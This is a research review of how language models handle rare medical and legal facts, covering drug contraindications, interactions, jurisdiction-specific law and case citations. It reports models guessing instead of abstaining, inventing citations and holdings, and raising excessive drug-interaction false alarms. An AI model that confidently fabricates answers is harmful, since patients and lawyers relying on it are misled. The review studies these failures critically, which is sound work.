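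When a drug has a rarely stated danger, the form of the question probably matters a great deal. "Is ciprofloxacin safe with myasthenia gravis?" puts the two names side by side, and much of the text that contains both is likely to discuss the danger. But a patient might instead describe a urinary infection, list several conditions including myasthenia gravis, and ask whether ciprofloxacin would work. Most of that message fits the strong link between the drug and the infection, so a model could recommend the drug even if it would have given the warning when asked directly, and a test made up only of direct questions would miss this failure.

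The consistency check would probably also miss an error caused by a dominant association, because the model is likely to repeat the error and the two matching recommendations would count as agreement. The check is more likely to catch an invented birthday, since there are hundreds of possible dates and a model is unlikely to give the same wrong one twice.

### Do benchmarks reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that developers select models using tests that reward guessing over admitting doubt. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply that contains factual errors scores 5 or 6.

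Ranking models by accuracy can favor those that guess over those that abstain, as two of OpenAI's smaller models show. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was right on 20.6% of questions and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, despite making nearly four times as many errors.

When the researchers told both models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed on almost every question. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its error rate rose to 76.7%. For each extra right answer, it gave almost ten extra wrong ones. Most of its original abstentions had therefore prevented wrong answers, a benefit that accuracy alone does not measure.

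The fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues support part of this theory by showing that training can change whether a model abstains on unfamiliar questions. It is less clear that public benchmarks led developers to reward guessing. The consistency experiment shows that accuracy scores would make a useful safeguard look bad, but it doesn't show that any company rejected one for that reason.

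Companies that face the same benchmarks have produced very different models. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. Since then, OpenAI's newest models have become more cautious and Anthropic's less cautious. Benchmark scoring may push all developers to build models that guess, but the developers' own choices evidently matter at least as much.

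Incentives alone also can't explain the negative scores at high penalties, because those models were given the scoring rule and would have done better by abstaining on every question. Training may have made guessing a habit that one instruction couldn't undo, or the models may have overestimated their chances of being right. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the models were overestimating their chances, a better scoring rule would help only if developers also trained them to judge those chances.

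Some incentives have already changed. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of its weight and the avoidance of hallucination 5%. The index can still penalize guessing, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over questions the model didn't answer correctly. For a model that is right on 60% of questions, wrong on 20% and abstains on 20%, an extra attempt raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 77%. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, which gives no credit for a piece of work that contains a material hallucination.

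The press has begun to reward caution as well. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put the model's low tendency to hallucinate in the headline. If the incentive account is right, guessing should decline as such attention grows. The declines at Google and OpenAI fit that prediction, but the rises at Anthropic don't, although they may only mean that accuracy still counts for more than caution. A developer could test the account properly by training two copies of a model that differ only in how post-training scores abstention, and publishing their error and abstention rates on rare facts.

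## Audits in medicine: contraindications, drug interactions, rare diseases and emergency protocols

Trivia tests are a poor guide to how often a model misses a drug warning. Medical audits test models on dangers that can injure patients, but few measure how often each danger appears in text. Rayeed and colleagues come closest to doing both. They measured how often ordinary writing mentions what a drug treats and what makes it dangerous, then tested language models on both kinds of fact.

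### How often ordinary writing mentions a drug's dangers

Widely used drugs have longer articles and more research papers than obscure ones, so Rayeed and colleagues compared each drug's contraindications with its own indications. They took 574 drugs from PrimeKG, a medical database whose links between drugs and diseases come from DrugCentral, and randomly picked three indications and three contraindications for each drug. Software searched for each disease by name in the drug's Wikipedia article, in about 40 abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research, and in the drug's FDA label, which they found for 472 of the drugs. Synonyms counted as mentions but broader terms did not, so "diabetes" alone did not count as a mention of type 1 diabetes.

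| Text searched | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Wikipedia and PubMed together | 29.0% | 15.9% |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% |
| Only the label's section on that kind of fact | 19.1% | 2.6% |

Half of each PubMed search targeted papers on harm, so a bias towards papers about treatment can't explain the gap. Papers on a drug's toxicity rarely mention the existing illnesses that make the drug unsafe.

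The name-pair counts that Kandpal and colleagues used can include articles that mention a disease for some other reason. Rayeed and colleagues therefore had a language model classify the matching sentences, and four people checked a sample of 160. In Wikipedia, 92% of the sentences that named a contraindicated disease described a danger. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers counted only sentences that stated the right relationship.

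The ratio of about two to one, though, arises partly because PrimeKG lists more than three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article about a drug with dozens of contraindications is bound to leave most of them out. In Wikipedia and PubMed together, the odds of a mention were about 2.2 times as high for indications as for contraindications. When the researchers adjusted for how many facts of each kind PrimeKG lists for a drug, the odds ratio implied by their figures fell to about 1.4. The remaining difference between indications and contraindications is still too large to attribute to chance.

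Even the FDA labels mentioned less than a quarter of either the indications or the contraindications, partly because PrimeKG often uses narrower names than the labels do, as with ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis. But narrow names explain few of the contraindications missing from Wikipedia. Accepting broader names there raised coverage by about 14 percentage points for indications and by less than 2 for contraindications.

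A tool that searched only the label's "Contraindications" section would miss nearly all of these dangers, because most of them appear as warnings elsewhere in the label. Among the contraindication sentences that people checked, 82–83% were warnings and 10–11% were formal prohibitions. Some were entries in a list of side effects, such as agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells. A "contraindication" in this study can therefore be an illness the drug may cause, as well as one that makes the drug unsafe to take.

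### What small models knew

Rayeed and colleagues tested closed-book knowledge by turning 600 indications and 600 contraindications into multiple-choice questions. Each had five options: the correct disease and four drawn at random from diseases associated with other drugs. The model had to complete a sentence such as "X is a drug that must not be given to patients who have", and the option with the highest average probability per token counted as its answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

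The study tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024. From the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy on indications rose by 18.3 points, from 31.5% to 49.8%, while accuracy on contraindications rose by only 5 points, from 22.2% to 27.2%. Accuracy on off-label uses, which are treatments that doctors give without formal approval, was between the two. Wikipedia also mentioned off-label uses more often than contraindications and less often than indications.

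This pattern is what we would expect if models fail on contraindications because text seldom mentions them. But a closer look at the 14-billion-parameter model shows that mentions in Wikipedia account for very little of the difference:

| 14-billion-parameter model | Wikipedia mentions the fact | Wikipedia does not |
|---|---|---|
| Indications correct | 84.2% | 42.9% |
| Contraindications correct | 40.0% | 26.2% |

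The model did slightly better on indications that Wikipedia omits than on contraindications that Wikipedia includes. If Wikipedia mentioned contraindications as often as indications, and the model's accuracy in each group stayed the same, the model's overall score on contraindications would rise from 27.2% to about 28.5%, closing about one point of a 23-point gap. The 40.0% comes from 40 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be from 26% to 55%, but even 55% is far below 84.2%.

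Rayeed and colleagues conclude in their abstract that models fail on medication safety because free text lacks the facts. These results don't support so strong a claim, and the paper's limitations section describes the link as a correlation. Rarity could still be the main cause, because a yes-or-no record of whether Wikipedia mentions a fact doesn't show how often the fact is stated. An article usually opens with what a drug treats, and thousands of other pages repeat it, while a warning may appear once in a long list. OLMo-2, one of the models in the study's later tests, has public training text, so researchers could count how often each fact appears there, which Rayeed and colleagues propose as a next step.

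Indications may also be easier to guess. A model that recognises a drug as an antibiotic can pick the only infection in a list of five diseases without having learned what that drug treats. Contraindications offer fewer clues, because the same liver, heart and kidney problems make many unrelated drugs dangerous.

The wording of the question is another possible cause. The question was about who must not take the drug, but most of the answers counted as correct were only warnings or side effects. A model might have learned that a drug can cause agranulocytosis and still not produce that word to complete a sentence about who must never take it.

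### Guessing and abstaining on harder questions

In a second test, Rayeed and colleagues replaced the random wrong options with closely related diseases where they could, and added the option "Not enough information to tell". They gave four models from three developers 450 questions about indications and 406 about contraindications.

| Model | Indications: correct | Contraindications: correct | Wrong | Abstained |
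|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.0% | 28.1% | 71.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.0% | 25.1% | 24.1% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 56.0% | 33.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 58.7% | 12.8% | 19.7% | 67.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B are about the same size and scored the same on indications, but OLMo-2 gave more than twice as many wrong answers about contraindications. This fits the view that a model's lack of knowledge and its tendency to guess have separate causes. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite abstained far more on contraindications than on indications (22.0% and 12.7%), so they could partly identify questions they could not answer.

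That ability was not good enough for safe use. When the models answered a contraindication question rather than abstaining, Qwen2.5-7B was right 51% of the time and the other three were right 28–39%. Even if a wrong answer did only as much harm as a right one did good, those three would have done better to abstain every time.

Some of the answers counted as errors may not be wrong, however. For ciprofloxacin, the expected answer was adult-onset myasthenia gravis, and Qwen2.5-7B chose "myasthenia gravis with thymus hyperplasia", which the FDA's warning also covers. A model can therefore fail this question even if it would give a patient all the information they need. In more than half of the questions, all four wrong options were closely related to the correct answer.

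### What a supplied passage changed

Rayeed and colleagues then repeated the harder questions, adding to the prompt a passage of up to 1,800 characters from the drug's Wikipedia article and PubMed abstracts. When the passage named the right disease, the three larger models gained 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on indications. The researchers conclude that models use written safety facts just as well as written benefits.

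The gains were similar, but with the disease named in the passage, the three models still averaged about 46% on contraindications, compared with 88% on indications. The passage therefore removed roughly half of the failures on indications but only a fifth of those on contraindications. This is probably due in part to passages that give warnings rather than prohibitions. A passage may say that a drug raises the risk of a heart attack without saying that people who have had one must not take it. After reading such passages, the models abstained slightly more on contraindications (42%, up from 36%), as a careful human reader might have done.

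When the passage did not mention the disease or its family, accuracy fell by 8.9 points on contraindications and 11.3 on indications, mainly because abstention rose by 33 and 26 points, respectively. Abstaining makes sense when the evidence is missing, but it also meant the models withheld some answers they could have given from memory. Passages that named only a broader family of diseases lowered accuracy on indications by 8.2 points and left accuracy on contraindications almost unchanged.

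The last experiment replaced the Wikipedia and PubMed passage with one from the drug's FDA label. On the 135 contraindication questions whose label named the condition, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. Accuracy over all contraindication questions rose by 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. Label passages made answers about indications worse, so the researchers recommend using them only for safety questions.

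For safety, the fall in wrong answers matters more than any of these gains. On all 726 questions about drugs with labels, the three models were right 43.1% of the time and wrong 30.8% of the time when they answered from memory. When they were given Wikipedia and PubMed passages for indications and label passages for contraindications, they were right 43.8% of the time and wrong 16.8% of the time. Wrong answers fell because the models abstained more often.

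A hospital should expect worse results than these. The researchers built each passage around any mention of the right answer, which a real search tool would not know in advance. They also told the system whether each question concerned a benefit or a danger, so the experiment does not test whether software can tell the two apart in patients' questions.

The study also cannot show how often today's leading assistants miss a contraindication. The largest model it tested has 14 billion parameters, and leading models may know more rare facts. When Google and Technion researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on obscure Wikipedia facts, it had stored nearly all of them. Multiple-choice questions also tend to overstate a model's ability, because recognising a disease in a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

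Larger models have struggled with a similar task, though these too are now old. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests whether models notice medication problems during simulated consultations, with 1,063 contraindication cases and 1,380 drug-interaction cases. Among the commercial models, ChatGLM-Turbo had the highest accuracy on contraindications, at 45.8%, and GPT-4 had the highest on interactions, at 30.4%. *RxSafeBench* groups its results by medical department, not by how often each danger appears in text, so they show a serious weakness but not whether it is linked to rarity.

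### Drug interactions: missed warnings and false alarms

Audits of language models on drug interactions have reached very different conclusions, largely because some count only the interactions a model misses and others also count false alarms. A missed interaction can injure a patient directly, while a false alarm can lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug. People who see many false alarms also learn to ignore the alerts.

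The most favourable results come from Achalme, Babin and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models detect drug-drug interactions leading to adverse drug reactions?* They gave three chatbots summaries of 104 adverse reaction reports from France's national database, 82 of which involved a drug interaction. ChatGPT detected 99% of the interactions, and Claude and Gemini each detected 95%. ChatGPT answered 66% of all the questions about these interactions correctly, Claude 68% and Gemini 33%.

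The chatbots were much worse at recognising when there was no interaction. In *TABIB*, a 2026 French benchmark by Touchent and de la Clergerie, each chatbot correctly identified between 36% and 68% of the 22 interaction-free reports and raised false alarms on the other 7 to 14.

In routine use, false alarms at this rate would outnumber the true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are taking a harmful combination. A chatbot that detects 95% of these cases and correctly clears 68% of the others would flag about 48 of the 50 but also 304 patients with no interaction, so only about one alert in seven would be correct. The patients in the French reports had also already been harmed, and descriptions of that harm may have made the interactions easier to detect than they would be from a new prescription.

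An audit in a Turkish hospital found an even stronger tendency to over-warn. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only interactions serious enough to change or avoid the treatment. They compared its 726 alerts with UpToDate, a commercial database that hospitals use to check interactions:

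| UpToDate's rating of the pair | GPT-5 alerts |
|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 21 |
| Consider changing the treatment | 59 |
| Monitor the patient | 262 |
| No action needed | 35 |
| No known interaction | 349 |

Only 80 of the alerts, or 11%, concerned drug pairs that UpToDate also rates as serious. Despite all these warnings, GPT-5 missed 25 of the 84 interactions for which UpToDate advises considering a change of treatment, or about 30%.

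The patient-level results in this audit are less reliable. The reported "sensitivity" of 69.8% compares how GPT-5 and UpToDate graded severity among patients with a serious interaction, so it is not a detection rate. The paper also reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions per patient, which is inconsistent with its finding that 84 of the 101 patients had at least one serious interaction.

UpToDate and its competitors are also imperfect standards. *Discordance in Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts for Antidotes* (Yaowaluk, Tangpanithandee and colleagues, 2025) checked 38 antidotes against 50 common drugs in Micromedex and WebMD. Micromedex flagged 100 pairs and WebMD 118, but only 64 pairs appeared in both. Their agreement on severity was slightly worse than chance. Some chatbot warnings that count as false alarms under one database might therefore count as correct under another.

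Longer medication lists make interactions harder to find. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and Llama 3 70B on 750 cases that three pharmacists had checked. When the models had to choose which of two drugs interacts with a third, they were right 82–87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they had to find the one interacting pair in a list of four to six drugs, accuracy was 69–80%. This is far better than guessing, since six drugs form 15 possible pairs, but many hospital patients take more than six drugs.

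The paper's discussion reports a miss rate of 24–30% for the most dangerous drug pairs, which doctors should never combine, but the accuracies in its results imply 20–26%. Every list contained exactly one interaction, so the test could not measure false alarms on safe lists. Blotske and colleagues note that conventional checking software makes no errors on the interactions in its own database.

Rarity cannot explain why a model detects fewer drug interactions in a longer text than in direct questions if the interactions are the same in both. Touchent and de la Clergerie tested seven small open models on 68 dangerous drug pairs from the French drug agency's list and 68 pairs with no listed interaction. They presented each pair alone, then inside a realistic clinical note of about 120 words. In five models, the detection rate was 16 to 74 percentage points lower in the notes. The other two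 gave no real sign that they could distinguish dangerous pairs from the others. One flagged every pair in both formats, and the other flagged almost none when they were presented alone but all of them in the notes.

The losses are consistent with Hu and colleagues' work on competing associations. The models had only 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may perform better.

Some results from the same benchmark suggest that familiarity may matter. Replacing generic drug names with brand names lowered one model's accuracy in grading severity by 38 points and another's by 9, with no clear change in the other five. One model found interactions when asked in English but only 7% of them in French, although the drugs' generic names are nearly the same in both languages, so it evidently had knowledge that it could not use in French. Brand names and French questions may be less common in training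 text, but nobody measured how often they appear, and a model may also follow instructions less well in French.

MedGemma 1.5, a specialised medical model, was no safer. In a yes-or-no test of 268 drug pairs, of which 200 were strictly contraindicated, it answered "no interaction" to 99% of them. It gave the same kind of false reassurance about almost every dangerous pair that ChatGPT gave about Paxlovid and verapamil.

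None of these audits compares common drug pairs with obscure ones. Achalme and colleagues sorted their cases into two levels by difficulty, not by how much people have written about each pair, and the chatbots did better on the first level. Drug lists from a real intensive-care ward mostly contain drugs that doctors often combine, and pharmacists who write test cases tend to choose interactions they consider important. The audits could therefore understate the error rate on obscure pairs, unless models can infer those interactions from general pharmacology.

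A better test would match drug pairs by severity and mechanism, count how many training documents state each interaction, and include safe pairs made from equally familiar drugs. Entity-linking software like the software Kandpal and colleagues used could give a rough count for open models.

### Rare diseases

Tests on rare diseases use conditions that few patients have, but rarity in patients is an unreliable guide to rarity in text. The evidence is also thin. Badhe and colleagues cite results from MIMIC-RD as a failure on long-tail knowledge. In that test, open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases, even though the prompt described the relevant signs and symptoms.

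A model could miss a rare disease even if it knows the disease well. Suppose a common disease affects 100 times as many people as a rare one, and a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely with the rare disease. The common disease is still ten times as probable, so it is the right first guess. A good doctor would also guess it first, then list the rare disease as a possibility and order a test. A score based only on patients who turned out to have rare diseases counts that first guess as an error, and it does not measure how well the model avoids false alarms in everyone else.

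The 60% figure also doesn't distinguish a confident wrong diagnosis from a list that leaves out the right one. To show that rarity in text is responsible, researchers would need to compare diseases that are equally rare in patients but differ widely in how much has been written about them. They could then ask each model for the symptoms of any disease it missed. A correct answer would show that the model had failed to diagnose the disease even though it could recall the symptoms.

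Other kinds of medical software can also be less reliable on drugs that rarely appear in patient records. *Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems trained on hospital records were much worse at recommending rarely prescribed drugs than common ones. The paper's own system, which adds invented patient records involving the rarer drugs, improved performance on those drugs by up to 30.9% over the best existing method. This is consistent with a shortage of examples being part of the cause, but the system also uses a language model to make its recommendations, which may account for some of the improvement.

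### Antidotes, poisonings and anaesthetic emergencies

There is even less evidence on seldom-used emergency protocols. The closest studies cover the relevant drugs or setting but do not test whether a model can recall what to do.

Yaowaluk and colleagues cover antidotes for cyanide, heavy metals, nerve agents and many other poisons. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini a file with 19 severe drug interactions and two databases' ratings of each, then asked them to resolve the differences between the ratings. The chatbots generally chose the more severe rating. The study did not ask them how to treat a poisoning or which drugs interact with an antidote.

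That choice may not be cautious in an emergency. Methylene blue, for example, treats methaemoglobinaemia, a condition in which the blood cannot carry enough oxygen, but it can also cause a dangerous reaction in people who take certain antidepressants. If such a patient could die without it, the doctor has to weigh that risk against the risk of a reaction, and an assistant that always reports the more severe warning could delay treatment.

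*ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* tests GPT-5 on 40 invented surgical patients. The cases combine widely used drugs, such as sertraline with fentanyl or warfarin with propofol. They are useful for studying routine surgery, but none tests the model on managing malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to some anaesthetics that doctors treat with dantrolene.

A protocol is also harder to recall than a single fact, because every step has to be right. If a model recalls each of eight steps correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole protocol right only about 66% of the time. Doses and time limits are often the most arbitrary parts, so the theory of singletons applies best to them.

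Emergency protocols that most doctors will never use may still be well represented in text, because textbooks, training courses and hospital guidelines repeat them. Variations such as the dose for a newborn, a substitute when the usual antidote is out of stock, or the telephone number of a regional poison centre are more likely to be rare. A useful test would score each step separately, include these variations, and record whether the model abstained or made up a number.

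### A case of bromide poisoning

Case reports can show that chatbot advice led to harm, but they rarely contain enough information to identify the cause of the error. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, developed hallucinations, and was diagnosed with bromide poisoning.

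The doctors did not have a record of his conversation, so nobody knows what he asked or exactly what the chatbot replied. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It said the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

The case does not show that rarity was the cause. Bromide poisoning is uncommon today, but it was familiar when many sedatives contained bromide, and older medical books describe it. Bromide can also replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the reply may have been a true statement about chemistry that became dangerous when the patient applied it to food. If so, the chatbot failed to establish what the question was about and left out a warning. It could have made both mistakes even if its training text described the danger many times.

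The doctors could have helped to separate these explanations by asking the same version of ChatGPT whether people can safely eat sodium bromide instead of salt. If it had warned against this, that would have shown that it had the knowledge and the original question had not brought it out. If it had said yes, a gap in its knowledge would have been more likely, and a sensible next step would have been to count how often public text warns against eating bromide.

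## Audits in law: local rules and little-cited cases

A drug's dangers are the same everywhere, so people around the world write about them, but a legal rule applies only within its jurisdiction. Each American state has its own statutes (laws passed by a legislature), cities and counties add ordinances, and individual courts set their own filing deadlines. A tenancy rule can bind millions of people and still appear in little more than a statute book and a few law firms' websites.

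Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the statutes of all 50 US states (1.8 million sections) and the regulations of 45 states (2.2 million sections). Few of these sections can attract much discussion online.

Court decisions have a long tail too. In countries such as the United States and Britain, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. They cite a few famous decisions very often and most others rarely. As with scholarly papers, a case's citation count is a rough estimate of how often text mentions the case.

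### The same problems in three cities

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models are more accurate about the law of some places than others. The researchers took 100 problems about housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic from a Reddit forum for legal advice. They rewrote each problem to remove any sign of where it happened, then set it in each of three cities: Los Angeles, London and Sydney. In one problem, a landlord still has a tenant's deposit 45 days after the lease ended.

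The researchers asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from late 2024, to answer each question, name the exact legal provision that supported the answer, and summarise that provision. They asked each model each question ten times and kept the most common reply. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. An error was minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and major otherwise.

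| City | Accurate | Minor error | Major error | Model said no written law applied | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 138 | 64 | 72 | 26 | 45% |
| London | 105 | 52 | 112 | 31 | 55% |
| Sydney | 88 | 45 | 138 | 29 | 61% |

These rates overstate how often a user would have received bad advice, because the lawyers graded the summary of the cited provision, not the answer. In the Los Angeles deposit case, the model correctly replied that the landlord had 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1), which counted as a minor error. Major errors are a better guide to harm, and their rates differed even more between cities, at 24%, 37% and 46%.

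Replies that no written law applied count as free of error, which favors Gemini because it gave 75 of the 86 such replies. The other two models cited a law for nearly all of the same problems, so Gemini probably missed a law in many of them. Excluding these replies raises its error rate from 53% to 71%.

Only 0.5% of the models' replies cited a law that did not exist. The other errors were wrong provision numbers or wrong accounts of what a provision requires. All three models named the same law for a given problem about 40% of the time, but the same provision only 8% of the time. They had learned the names of the laws much better than the contents, as we would expect if writers often name a statute but seldom explain a particular clause.

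The clearest contrast is between two laws cited in the Sydney replies. Of the 33 replies that cited the Fair Work Act, an Australian federal employment law, 39% contained an error. All 32 replies that cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, contained an error, major or minor.

Some of that gap comes from the subject, because housing questions were harder than employment questions in all three cities. The error rate was 12 points higher on housing than on employment in Los Angeles, where both subjects fall mainly under Californian law, and 13 points higher in London, where both fall mainly under national law. In Sydney, where employment falls under federal law and housing under state law, it was 37 points higher. So roughly two-thirds of the Sydney gap seems to have some other cause, although each of these rates comes from only 25 problems.

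Curran and colleagues, citing Kandpal and colleagues' work on long-tail knowledge, suggest that accuracy may differ between places because some laws are discussed in more text than others. They could not see the models' training text, so they used each jurisdiction's population as a stand-in. California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. London doesn't fit the pattern of fewer errors in larger jurisdictions, because the models made more errors there than in Los Angeles even though London's main statutes cover more people than California's. One possible reason is that California gathers its laws into a few large codes. The models cited 37 different laws in their replies for Los Angeles and 78 in those for London. The study shows that accuracy varies with place, but its design can't show that scarcity of text is responsible.

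The paper also reports that errors were less common when the "majority sample frequency" was high. This is the number of identical replies among the ten, not a measure of how often something appears in training text. A low number may be a sign that the model is guessing.

### Famous and obscure court decisions

An earlier audit, *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), found similar unevenness within the US federal courts. The researchers drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of court and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The questions ranged from which court decided a case to what legal principle it established. On questions with a recorded answer to check against, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern of their errors is still informative.

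The models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on cases from the 13 courts of appeals, and worst on cases from the 94 district courts, where most federal cases begin. The comparison is not quite fair because one question asks which court decided a case. The standard form of a Supreme Court citation identifies the court, while a district court citation leaves up to 94 possibilities.

A comparison within the Supreme Court avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's decisions by a score that is higher for cases cited by many other decisions, especially much-cited ones. The models made fewer errors on higher-scoring cases, but for every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply only above about the 90th percentile, so most of the improvement was limited to a small group of landmark cases.

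The models also did poorly on the court's oldest and newest decisions. New decisions have had little time to be cited, which fits the rarity explanation, but some may have appeared too late to be in the training text.

Differences between regions are harder to explain by rarity. Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on those covering California and New York, which produce much important commercial law. They did worst on the court for the District of Columbia, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. If an influential court's decisions attract more discussion, the rarity explanation implies that the models should have done well on this court.

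For questions without a recorded answer, such as a case's central holding (the legal principle it established), Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice and counted contradictory answers. This method misses mistakes that appear in both answers, so the true error rate may have been much higher. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson later checked 300 of the answers about holdings by hand and found only 42 without a hallucination (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

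### Newer models

Recent models know much more case law. In October 2026, Demir (*Commit or Abstain?*) gave models only a case's citation and five possible holdings. The strongest picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one time in five for guessing.

Producing the right citation from memory is much harder than recognising a holding. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on legal research questions based on 1,000 recent US court opinions, asking which authorities the court had cited. The scoring penalised both missed and wrong citations. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. When models did badly on this and two related tasks, they nearly always named specific cases instead of expressing uncertainty.

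That score exaggerates the problem, because a model that named a real and relevant case got no credit if the court had not cited it. Neither result separates famous cases from obscure ones, so both averages could hide a large gap between the two.

Tests suggest that language models are weak on the fine detail of statutes, even those that govern more than a billion people. *CLaw* (2025) tested recall of Chinese national statutes. For many of them, even the best model's accuracy on individual paragraphs and subparagraphs was mostly below 50%, though models sometimes recalled the general area of the law. In some of its errors, DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, mixed text from unrelated provisions or invented new ones.

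Hariri and Ho built 3,700 questions from the US Department of Labor's comparison of state unemployment insurance rules, which its lawyers compile. The best of five models from 2024 answered only 68% correctly, even with a search system supplying passages of state law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a test in which legal research tools that use retrieval also made mistakes, on 17% to 33% of queries.

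The unemployment questions would make a good test of rarity because they ask the same thing about every state and have official answers. Researchers could count how often an open model's training text states each state's rule, ask the model closed-book, and see whether accuracy rises with the count. They would need to separate out the states that copy the federal model law, since a model could answer for those without knowing anything about the state. None of these audits covers county ordinances or the filing rules of lower courts, which probably appear in text even less often.

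### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a public database of similar matters from around the world. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

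The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. Charlotin attributes the drop mainly to better models, though more careful checking by lawyers could also explain it. The latest figures may still rise as courts deal with older filings. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI, so the counts can't be turned into an error rate.

They can't show which country's law models know best, either. Charlotin covers the United States particularly well because its court records are easier to obtain. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. The smaller British number doesn't mean that models are more accurate about British law, and the results for London and Los Angeles suggest that they are less accurate.

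Whether a made-up case in these filings shows the effect of rarity depends on the real authority that should have appeared in its place. The made-up case's own attestation count can't explain why the model produced it, because every other case the model could have made up also has a count of zero. If a little-cited decision supported the argument and the model could not recall it, rarity may be the cause. If a famous decision supported it, the model probably failed to recall something that many documents mention. If no decision supported it, there was nothing to recall, and the correct output was a statement that none was found.

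The database records what was wrong with a filing, which is not enough to tell these situations apart. To do so, lawyers would have to sample the invented citations, search for a real case that supports each argument, and look up how often other decisions cite that case.

There is good evidence that models invent answers when no right one exists. Dahl and colleagues asked models for the year in which the Supreme Court overruled decisions that it had never overruled, and most of the models often supplied one. Demir found the same tendency in newer models. Each question gave them an excerpt from a court opinion, five possible holdings for a case it cited, and the option "none of these". In the 1,670 questions where none of the holdings was right, six text-generating models still picked one between 38% and 86% of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning,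 so larger ones may be more cautious. A person who asks for a case that supports a weak argument is asking much the same kind of question.

Many filings misuse real cases. On 19 October 2026, Demir counted 933 matters in the database, 42% of the total at the time, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Even well-known cases are misused. Liu and colleagues describe a filing with an invented quotation from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a leading Supreme Court decision on courts' power to punish misconduct. Although the decision is very well attested, most of its individual sentences are not.

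The format of a citation does fit the rarity explanation. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of a series of court reports, and those numbers are as arbitrary as a birthday. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a citation combines these real numbers with the name of a different case.

Their main experiment, however, shows that models can cite more obscure cases and still make fewer errors. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT released from 2023 to 2025 and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had themselves been cited a median of over 500 times, and about 25% of its citations were false. The GPT-4o versions cited much less famous cases, with a median as low as 105, and only 1.23% of the best version's citations were false. The later GPT-5.1 was worse, at 6.57%.

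All eight versions received the same tasks, so the obscurity of the law can't explain why their error rates differed. GPT-5.1 may have recalled fewer citations correctly, or it may have guessed more often when it could not recall one. Liu and colleagues counted only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so the rates leave out real cases that the models misdescribed.

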